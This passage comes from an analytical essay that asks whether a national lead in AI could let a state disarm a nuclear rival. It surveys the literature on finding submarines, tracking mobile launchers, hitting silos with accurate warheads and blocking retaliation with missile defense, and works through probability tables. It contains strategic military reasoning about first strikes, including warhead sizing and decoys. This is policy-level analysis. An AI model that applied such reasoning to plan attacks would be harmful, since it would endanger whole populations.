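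That would probably be hard, judging by his own figures. The remaining 31 to 51 percent of spending at the two companies goes to production, including materials and factory labor. If AI made research and administration free but left production costs alone, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require large savings in the factory and among suppliers. It would bring the $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the price of the missile it has to stop, and reaching $100,000 would require a hundredfold cut.

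In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale forecasts that the price of a current American interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor needs a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to make concrete and manual labor cheaper. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of about four. It would fall further if several interceptors shared a site, as Pimpale suggests.

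A lagging state could still lose the race at equal prices if it were much poorer. Pimpale points out that earlier arms races ended in treaties because the races hurt both sides about equally. Each round would cost an AI leader less than it cost its rival, so the leader would have less reason to stop.

### Sensors that act against the deterrent

Brodie pointed out that old missiles don't have to fight newer ones. But this would matter little if AI gave the leading state much better sensors and interceptors, because these work directly against the missile. A submarine that can still destroy Moscow is no use if the Russian navy can sink it first. Waltz thought it was fairly simple to keep weapons safe from attack, but Pimpale in effect argues that AI could make it hard.

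To retaliate, the lagging state would only need ways to fool the leader's sensors and interceptors or give them too many targets. It would not need equally good ones of its own, an advantage that the owner of an old battleship lacked.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts this would be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), from his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts better sensors could find even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give a country complete military dominance.

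Aschenbrenner compares a large lead in AI to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition did not need a perfect victory. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. The remaining 1 percent is about three weapons, more than the two nuclear bombs that Waltz thought would deter Libya. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar point about tiny drones that would block missile launchers. The drones would probably miss some launchers, which could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

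An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, also doubts that a first strike alone would succeed, but argues that a deterrent only gives a state more time. In the Cold War, each new weapon arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to use them. AI could bring many such advances at once. Only a state with its own advanced AI could use the time gained by deterrence to protect its weapons in new ways.

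The essay therefore predicts that China will keep its deterrent and that the smaller nuclear states will be the most exposed. It predicts that Russia will decline economically until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. This danger differs from a disarming strike because Russia's missiles could still work throughout the decline.

### Everything has to work at once

Lalwani and Winter-Levy made the opposing case in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and again in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They think AI could help with all three ways to disarm a rival: destroying its weapons, cutting its command network and stopping its missiles. But getting much better at finding submarines is not enough if truck-mounted missiles escape, and the attacker must succeed everywhere within minutes or hours.

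Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of success at each of four tasks: preventing a quick launch, destroying every submarine, destroying every mobile launcher and destroying every silo. If the chances are independent, it succeeds at all four only about 81 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, it would need about a 99.75 percent chance at each task.

Pimpale's answer is missile defense, because it can make up for failures elsewhere. If it stopped every surviving missile in nine out of ten cases where something else failed, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 81 to about 98 percent. That is still below the roughly 99 percent an attacker needs when its loss from retaliation would be 100 times its possible gain.

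The chances are also unlikely to be independent. The victim might have a secret reserve of missiles, or might have fed false data to the AI system that planned the whole attack. If there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden error that would ruin the plan, the chance of success can't exceed 95 percent, however good the sensors are. Armies usually find such errors by practicing. Winter-Levy points out that nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, and that testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, whose accuracy would be limited by its knowledge of the rival's best-kept secrets.

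Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon "with 100% certainty." In peacetime, a small doubt should be enough to keep him from attacking first, though he might accept more risk if he feared that China was about to strike.

How much doubt is enough to deter a first strike also depends on what leaders consider a success. Winter-Levy describes a split among nuclear experts. Most academics think destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Waltz firmly held the academic view. If leaders think more like American planners, an AI lead could make them bolder long before it gave them a perfect first strike.

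### Cheap countermeasures and simple weapons

Lalwani and Winter-Levy also doubt that the lagging state would need comparable AI to respond. It could cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive its missile trucks faster, though faster driving would make an accident with a nuclear missile more likely. AI could also improve the deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that makes it harder to know where the enemy's weapons are.

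Most Cold War analysts believed that the side trying to preserve its deterrent would win this kind of competition. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, lists their reasons, including the ease of hiding submarines and hardening silos, and the enormous damage that even a few dozen warheads could do. His article, which introduces a journal issue on newer technologies such as small satellites, machine learning and cyber weapons, concludes that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". This is strong evidence that today's technology is not already ending deterrence, but weaker evidence about a state whose AI could invent and build new systems much faster than its rival, since past competitions were between states that both depended on human engineers.

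Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are simple machines. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s. The weapons are not connected to a network, so an AI system cannot hack them directly, though it might attack the systems that carry launch orders. This simplicity protects weapons only from hacking, since a submarine without computers would be just as exposed to a sensor that could detect its hull.

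A desperate state could also make a nuclear threat that doesn't depend on delivering warheads to its rival. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, which could damage the world's climate. Interceptors would be useless against this. Pimpale considers a related idea, the salted bomb, which a state would explode on its own territory to spread radioactive fallout. He concedes that enough of these bombs would probably deter even a state with a significant AI advantage, although they would kill far more of the lagging state's people than the leader's. So even if AI made submarines and missiles ineffective, a state might turn to a cruder deterrent that is more dangerous to everyone.

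Nuclear deterrence has never protected everything, so a country leading in AI could gain a great deal without disarming its rivals. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to risk American cities over Ukraine was not believable. In such wars, the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. They argue that if China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Some protection would remain even for much weaker countries. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have little power to make it give way on issues it cares about.

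### How fast a lead becomes hardware

The two cases disagree most about speed. Winter-Levy compares the time an AI lead takes to become a military advantage with the time a threatened state takes to adapt. If the advantage comes first, the threatened state is vulnerable until it adapts. He and Lalwani expect states to adapt in time if AI advances gradually, but they admit that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion.

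Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and does not assume a fast takeoff. Its AI systems work like tireless colleagues and are not necessarily superintelligent. He estimates that once a state had a sufficient lead, it would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival, and that building the missile defenses would take three to five years. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade and thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved quickly enough.

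AI has advanced faster than Pimpale assumed. He expected that in the early 2030s, AI systems would complete multi-day software tasks on their own. They already finish many day-long tasks, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. His date for automated engineering may therefore be too late, although writing software is easier to automate than testing a rocket.

But the present lead is small. Pimpale put the American lead over China at seven months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger. Even so, if China stayed seven months behind, it would have equally good AI engineers for most of a construction program lasting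 several years. Pimpale's scenario needs a wider gap, which he expects once governments guard AI research more closely and the best systems speed up their own development.

Faster research also doesn't shorten every stage of a military program. Pimpale refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *f* of a project's time can be sped up by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by

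1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If thinking and design take 80 percent of a ten-year program and AI does them instantly, the remaining experiments, construction and testing still take two years. If thinking and design take only half of the program, the rest still takes five years. Pimpale adds that mass production depends on know-how that factory workers have never written down, which AI may not be able to supply.

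Procurement is slow. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is scheduled to complete it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The class should serve until late in the century. In a thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century. Before the last of the 12 submarines deployed, it would have passed the level once expected at the end of their service. Sensors based on that research would still have to be built and placed in the ocean.

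Slow construction would hold back the leading state too, though some companies build much faster than shipyards do. SpaceX launched its first large batch of Starlink satellites in 2019 and now has roughly 10,000 in orbit. The lagging state can also move quickly, because it can change patrol routes or put up netting without a new class of submarine. Even expanding a nuclear arsenal can take less time than building a submarine. SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 620 in 2026.

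The leading state would also find it hard to combine surprise with missile defense. Pimpale thinks a sudden attack would be easiest, because in peacetime most of a country's bombers and mobile launchers are at known bases. But he admits that a large missile defense would be almost impossible to hide during the years it took to build, and the other state could use those years to disperse its launchers and add warheads. The other state would get no such warning if the leader used AI to analyze satellite images and intercepted signals that it already collected. Winter-Levy thinks a breakthrough of this kind could open a more serious window of vulnerability, because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to respond. But better analysis would not stop the missiles that survived the attack.

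Armed forces may also be slow to use AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. The same is true of the lagging state, whose officers may resist measures to protect their weapons, as the Strategic Air Command did in the 1950s.

### What would settle it

Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and called for large studies. The most useful figures for the cost argument would be the yearly price and construction time of the same satellite or interceptor at companies that rely heavily on AI. If prices fell by half and then leveled off, the cost-exchange ratio would probably still favor retaliation. A tenfold fall that included factory costs would greatly strengthen Pimpale's case.

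Governments could test whether hiding or finding is ahead by using AI to hunt their own forces. A navy could send out a few submarines, and an army could move dummy launchers around a large training area, while AI systems tried to follow them. The crews would have a small budget and little notice to invent countermeasures. If AI saw through each new trick within a week, the attacker would have the advantage, but if a few thousand dollars of netting defeated each improvement in the AI for months, the side that wants to retaliate would have it. Even after many trials, an attacker would be unsure, because it could not know which tricks its rival was saving for a real war.

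## Can submarines, mobile missiles and silos all be found and destroyed at once?

The tapped cable in the Sea of Okhotsk was part of a much larger American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied that effort in "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), which Winter-Levy summarized in the 80,000 Hours interview. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter or change how it used them, and the Americans became better at tracking them than most people realize. Winter-Levy added that the Americans never became good enough at it for a disarming strike.

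Geography helped the Americans. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to reach the open Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States laid underwater microphones across this gap. In deep water, sound moves slowest at a certain depth, and waves that travel above or below that depth bend back toward it, so a faint noise can carry for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then searched for its exact location.

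*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) quotes David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, as recalling of Soviet submarines in the mid-1980s that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". But *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) dates the "happy time" of American submarine hunting to 1960–1980 and calls the next decade one of "acoustic parity". By then the Americans were also relying on intercepted messages and on following submarines from the moment they left port, so quieter machinery alone had not made the Soviet submarines safe.

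The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. James Fanell, a retired Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

### Sound in seawater

Sound is still the main way to find a submarine. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the hunter, but it gives the direction of a noise and not its distance. The hunter has to maneuver to work out where the noise is coming from. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American systems could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide that leads to the Pacific. Stefanick reports their ranges:

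| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophones towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long line of hydrophones on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol have little reason to move fast, so the lower ranges matter more. Detection also depends on background noise, which can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer in the deep South China Sea. In the Barents Sea, noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in power. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming oceans are changing how sound travels. Software trained on old recordings may therefore do worse in future.

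AI can help find submarines by picking out weaker signals. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

False alarms explain much of this caution. If a listening network checks a million sounds an hour and mistakes one in 10,000 for a submarine, it will report 100 false detections every hour, in an ocean that may hold ten real submarines. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss faint submarines. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A superhuman AI could get closer to this limit than human engineers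 have, but getting past it would require better sensors or better places to put them.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 km. A submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away and avoid the area. This is a serious drawback when hunting submarines in enemy waters, but it hardly matters to a navy guarding its own. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", seas near home that their ships, aircraft and air defenses can protect. They can place loud transmitters there and scatter silent receivers around them to detect intruding submarines.

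### Magnetism, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this distortion from about 1 km away. Chinese researchers developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could reportedly detect it from 6 km. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 km it is 216 times weaker than at 1 km, and a decoy could easily imitate it. At 6 km, the detector covers a circle of only 113 square kilometers, so it is useful mainly to a hunter who already knows roughly where to look.

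Pimpale puts more weight on satellites because they could search whole oceans. In his shorter article, he writes that radar can detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface "in certain conditions". This is true, but missile submarines usually avoid those conditions. Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes show the chance of detection falling sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, when the wind is high, or when the radar is far above the sea and moving in a way that blurs the image. The easiest submarines to detect would be attack submarines moving fast in shallow water, such as American ones hunting in a Chinese bastion. Wake radar might therefore do more to protect China's missile submarines than to expose America's.

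Lidar measures laser light that bounces back from underwater objects. It can find a submarine that is barely moving, and Pimpale puts its reach at 200 meters below the surface. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 meters deep, so if the water were clear enough, a submarine there could not dive out of reach. In the open ocean, a submarine has room to go deeper.

Power is one obstacle to finding submarines with a satellite's laser. A satellite in low orbit covers about 7,000 meters every second, so to hit a 10-meter-wide hull with three pulses, it must fire about 2,000 times a second. At one joule per pulse, this takes a 2-kilowatt laser. Stefanick compares this with laser weapons, which start at around 10 kilowatts. The satellite also could not distinguish the hull from any other object 10 meters across.

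Clouds are another obstacle. Over the Taiwan Strait, for example, they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. But if clouds hid each of five widely separated submarines half the time, independently, all five would be visible at once only about 3 percent of the time. If clouds hid each one 70 percent of the time, this would fall to about 0.2 percent. The attacker would also need the skies to stay clear long enough to aim and strike.

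Pimpale's most speculative idea is to find submarines by detecting neutrinos, particles that their reactors emit and no shielding can stop. Almost all neutrinos pass through detectors too, which is why the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan holds about 50,000 tons of water. A recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg, but the density of neutrinos falls with the square of the distance from the reactor, so it is a million times lower at 10 km than at 10 meters. If AI found a way to detect them from far away, it would overturn most of the case for submarines, but nobody knows whether such a method is physically possible.

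### Following a submarine for months

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* urges American policymakers to prepare for a day when thousands of drones make missile submarines vulnerable. AI would help most with piloting the drones. An underwater drone that follows a submarine must avoid nets, reefs and patrols for weeks without instructions, and AI agents have improved quickly at long tasks.

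Energy and communication are harder to improve with software. A Chinese study of a large drone with a hydrogen and oxygen power system calculated a range of 560 km at 19 km per hour, or about 2,780 km at half that speed. This gives the drone little more than a day at the higher speed and about 12 days at the lower. To follow a submarine throughout a patrol of months, it would have to pass the job to another drone every week or two, at a place that neither could predict. If drones can contact one another only within 10 km, there must always be one within that distance. Spacing them 10 km apart over 10 million square kilometers takes

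10,000,000 / 10² = 100,000 drones,

plus more for repairs and travel. Doubling the distance cuts the number to 25,000, but a louder signal also makes it easier for the submarine to hear them. Stefanick thinks even 10 km would probably not be covert. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but the drone would then need the same expensive quieting as a full-sized submarine.

China is developing underwater drones and a program called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz (2026) stressed in testimony to a US commission on China that public information about both is limited and that his conclusions were tentative.

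Stefanick also worked out how long a search by attack submarines would take. Five missile submarines hide in separate areas of 600,000 square kilometers each, and two hunters search each area. A hunter hears everything within 10 km and moves at 10 km per hour, so it sweeps 200 square kilometers an hour. The pair can cover its area once in about 63 days. But a moving target may slip into water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it after *t* days follows the standard formula for random search:

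P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/63).

The hunters need about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding any one submarine. The chance that they have found all five is only 77 percent by then, and about 10 percent after 60 days. These figures favor the hunters by assuming that they know the patrol areas, get no false alarms and meet no resistance. To reach 95 percent in one day, they would have to search nearly 190 times as fast. Doubling the range of their hydrophones would only double their search rate. American missile submarines also patrol areas at least ten times larger than those assumed here. A hunter that finds its target on the tenth day must keep following it until the others have found theirs.

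An attacker can avoid having to search for submarines by following them from port, but the defender can watch the exits for hunters. It can also have its missile submarines pass over friendly sensors that will detect anything behind them, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". If the defender's sensors find hunters at rate *a* and the hunters find missile submarines at rate *b*, the defender makes the first detection with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is three times *b*, that probability is 75 percent. Decoys improve the defender's odds. A simple decoy plays a recording of a submarine, and Russia advertises a drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail over 1,400 km.

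Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond. His study is convincing about known sensors, but it assumes that both sides' technology will improve roughly in parallel, which wouldn't happen if one side had a large lead in AI. He considers AI that sorts sounds and produces fake ones, but not AI that designs new sensors. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead could build a system to find submarines in two to four years. But he concedes that no single sensor would be enough, and he has not shown that combining several weak ones would track submarines reliably.

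### Trucks on roads

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large vehicles on land. A satellite with synthetic aperture radar combines radar echoes from many points along its orbit into one sharp picture, even at night or through clouds. Pimpale says these satellites now pass over a given place about every 30 minutes. In 2028, the United States plans to start launching a group of satellites that would watch moving vehicles continuously. Machine learning can search satellite images for launchers, using the many photographs of them from military parades.

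The longer a mobile launcher has gone unseen, the more land an attacker has to destroy. Suppose a launcher can drive 40 km per hour in any direction, and one warhead can wreck any launcher within 3 km.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2,234 km² | 79 |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 |
| 1 minute | 1.4 km² | 1 |

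Roads and mountains would shrink these areas. The first row roughly describes a 30-minute gap between satellites followed by a 10-minute missile flight. The second row applies if the attacker tracks its targets continuously up to the moment of launch, and the third applies if it can also redirect warheads in flight.

Thomas MacDonald, now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thinks such calculations often assume that crews make poor choices. In his seminar paper *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated how hard launchers are to track when they are used well. Crews can move between shelters when no satellite is overhead, although this stops working once coverage is continuous. Steep valleys block radar aimed from the side, and wire mesh over a road blocks radar as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Four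 convincing decoys for every launcher multiply the number of targets by five. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites and move its launchers during the resulting gaps in coverage.

Pimpale expects the attacker and defender to go through several rounds of countermeasures. Cloth over the mesh would stop ordinary cameras, but lasers might detect exhaust gases leaking through it. The defender could seal the tunnels and filter the air, or run the trucks on electricity. By then it would have spent a great deal on a fixed network of tunnels and lost the main advantage of trucks, their ability to use any road. Pimpale accepts that many launchers would probably survive in such a network. He estimates that a defender could put up the simpler covers within months.

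None of this protects launchers that are still at their peacetime bases when an attack comes. Keeping even a few out at all times would force an attacker to work out how to track them before a surprise attack, but it would also increase wear and the risk of accidents, and make the weapons harder to control.

### Silos and accurate missiles

A silo cannot hide, so its safety depends on how close a warhead lands. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads fall. If an explosion can destroy the silo from a distance *R*, the chance that one working warhead will do so is

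P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

With an *R* of 100 meters, a CEP of 100 meters gives a 50 percent chance of destroying the target, 50 meters gives 94 percent, and 25 meters gives more than 99.99 percent. *R* grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so halving the CEP raises the chance as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Pimpale reports that they observed that several countries already had short- and medium-range missiles accurate enough for half their warheads to land within 50 meters of the target, though no intercontinental ones that accurate. At that accuracy, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons). At 10 to 15 meters, a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough.

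Small warheads would produce far less fallout, and by Pimpale's own rough estimate, a disarming strike with them could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Casualties depend on how many targets a country has and how close people live to them, so an estimate for a few isolated sites in a small country would be a poor guide to Russia or China. A 1986 study he cites simulated attacks on the United States with large warheads. Fallout from strikes on the silos killed 2.2 to 14.9 million people, and explosions at the bomber bases killed another 4.2 to 6.7 million because those bases are closer to cities. To keep deaths low, an attacker would have to use small weapons on the bomber bases too, and leave the capital alone.

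Since 2017 China has dug hundreds of new silos, so an attacker would now need many more warheads. Better guidance does not remove this need, because some missiles always fail. Suppose 5 percent of warheads fail, independently of one another, and every warhead that works destroys its silo. Firing two warheads at each of the 400 American silos would leave one silo intact on average, with a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. Three warheads per silo would lower that chance to about 5 percent, and four to about 0.25 percent. Four per silo would require 1,600 warheads, nearly all of the roughly 1,800 that Russia has deployed. China's whole stockpile of about 620 is too small for even two per silo.

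Silos were becoming vulnerable to a large, accurate arsenal before AI mattered, and AI would mainly improve guidance and planning. A country could still launch its silo missiles before the incoming warheads arrived, but Waltz did not want a deterrent to depend on that.

### The chance that something survives

If an attacker strikes *n* targets and destroys each with independent probability *p*, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ. The last column gives the *p* needed to reduce this chance to 1 percent. A 1 percent chance is about enough to deter an attacker that stands to lose 100 times as much as it could gain.

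| Targets | p = 95% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% | 99.98% |

If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines at sea, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one survived to retaliate. If the attacker had the same chance of destroying each of sixty scattered launchers, at least one would almost certainly survive.

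Real attacks would not be independent, because an attacker would probably find all ten submarines with the same kind of sensor and the same software. Suppose this method has a 95 percent chance of working against the whole fleet and otherwise fails against all of it. Each submarine still has a 5 percent chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors is still half a submarine. But the chance that at least one survives falls from 40 percent to 5 percent, so complete success is much more likely than the table suggests.

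It also makes failure much worse. If the method fails, all ten submarines survive, and ten American submarines could carry 800 to 1,000 warheads. More weapons would not reduce the attacker's 5 percent risk, because it comes from being wrong about where the submarines are. The defender can raise this risk by hiding its forces in unrelated ways, for example by giving its submarines different sound signatures or its launchers different kinds of cover, so that the attacker needs several methods to work at once.

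### Small arsenals

Waltz thought even poor countries could protect a nuclear force, and better sensors threaten this claim more than his claims about the superpowers. The number of hiding places matters more than the number of warheads. If Pakistan kept all its warheads at ten sites, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each site would face only a 10 percent chance that any site survived. At 60 sites, the chance would be 45 percent. A great power could aim four warheads at each of the 60 sites using only 240 warheads, a small part of its arsenal.

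Small states also have fewer ways to hide or protect their weapons. Most have no satellites to warn of an attack, no large navy to guard the waters where submarines hide, and no means of shooting down an enemy's satellites. An AI system could search years of stored satellite images for the construction habits and guard routines that have revealed secret weapons before, and it would have less land to cover in a small country. A regional rival would not need to lead in AI itself if a more advanced ally shared the results.

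Britain is an exception because it normally has only one missile submarine at sea. An attacker would need only a 99 percent chance of sinking it, but a quiet submarine in the Atlantic is about as hard to find as an American one. India also has missile submarines but far less experience with them. North Korea relies mainly on land-based missiles, which are within reach of American and South Korean sensors.

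Secrecy about the size of an arsenal still helps protect it. An attacker can count Britain's submarines, but the figure of 60 North Korean warheads is an outside estimate. Even if an AI found 60, the attacker could not be sure that there were no more. Waltz's argument relied heavily on this doubt, which better sensors would reduce but not remove. The doubt is weakest when a country has just built its first few bombs and foreign intelligence agencies have watched its factories for years. AI could therefore lengthen the period in which a new nuclear state is vulnerable to attack. Scattering the weapons early would shorten that period but leave the state with somewhat less control over them.

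Pimpale doesn't analyze the small arsenals, saying only that an attacker would use much the same tactics against them. Someone could model them country by country, using different numbers of hidden sites and allowing for warheads the attacker doesn't know about.

### What a test would have to measure

For submarines, the useful measurement is how long a system can track every one at sea at once and how many false tracks it produces, since a single detection proves little. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the US Navy, already checks its models of how well attack submarines hide against full-scale tests at sea. Similar tests could use a laser flown over a slow submarine at 100, 200 and 300 meters, in murky coastal water and clear ocean. For mobile launchers, tests should measure how often every real launcher is in view at once when the crews know the satellites' schedules and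 have decoys.

Repeated success would be better evidence than one impressive trial, but an attacker would need a very large number of trials. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 99 percent. It needs about 3,000 for the 99.9 percent rate required against ten submarines, and about 15,000 for the 99.98 percent rate required against 60 targets. A navy that hunted one of its own submarines every day would take more than eight years to complete 3,000 trials, and the rival could change its own submarines or their patrols in the meantime.

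## Can surviving weapons be blocked by missile defense or attacks on command networks?

An attacker that failed to sink every submarine could escape retaliation only by shooting down the warheads in flight or by keeping the launch order from reaching the crew. Waltz treated effective missile defense as an exception to his theory, because surviving weapons deter only if they can reach their targets. One American missile submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would have to stop roughly that many.

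### Three phases of flight

A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains what a defender could do in each phase of the flight.

A missile's boost phase, when its engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is bright, and the missile still holds all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But an interceptor on land, at sea or in the air usually has to launch within about 500 km of the missile, less than a minute after sensors detect it. Many Russian and Chinese silos are too far inland for interceptors to get that close.

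The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, because the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The only system that defends the whole continental United States works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each with a "kill vehicle" that steers into the warhead. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Only interceptors close to the target can respond in that time, so they can protect a city or a command post but not a country.

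The midcourse system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, under easier conditions than in a war. In every successful test, the organizers chose a time when sunlight made the target stand out against a dark background. They never launched several missiles at once, and any decoys they used were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. The Pentagon's testing office says the full system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists don't expect it to do much better within 15 years.

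In April 2024, Iran attacked Israel with slow drones, cruise missiles and about 120 ballistic missiles. Roughly half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that the defenders stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. Aschenbrenner cited the defense as a 99 percent success, but that figure includes the drones and cruise missiles. The ballistic missiles flew at about 3 km per second, while warheads on intercontinental missiles travel at more than 7 km per second.

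### Decoys

A light balloon follows the same path through space as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. A country can release many metal-coated balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor picks up the objects only about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Air resistance strips the balloons away only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

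If the defenders can't tell which object is the warhead, they have to shoot at all of them. They would fire four or five interceptors at each object. Even at four, a single warhead with ten convincing decoys would use up all 44 interceptors. The United States plans to add 21 newer interceptors that can each attack several objects and cost more than half a billion dollars apiece.

An attacker can also interfere with the sensors. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere creates a cloud of charged gas hundreds of kilometers wide that blocks or bends radar signals. The defense could cause this itself if a warhead exploded when an interceptor hit it.

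### How many warheads get through

Suppose a defense stops each warhead with probability *p*, independently of the others. Out of *n* warheads, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) get through, and the chance of stopping them all is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number through, of 10 | Chance of stopping all 10 | Average number through, of 100 | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
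| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% |

A missile defense that stops 90 percent of warheads lets about ten out of 100 through. One that stops 99 percent lets one through on average and stops all 100 only 37 percent of the time. The defense would have to stop 99.99 percent to bring the chance of any explosion down to 1 percent, which is about the level at which an attack becomes tempting when the loss is 100 times the gain.

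Firing several interceptors at each warhead would help if the interceptors failed independently. At the 55 percent hit rate in the test record, four interceptors would stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and stop all ten warheads about 66 percent of the time. But if a decoy fools the first interceptor, it will probably fool the next three as well, so the extra shots may add little.

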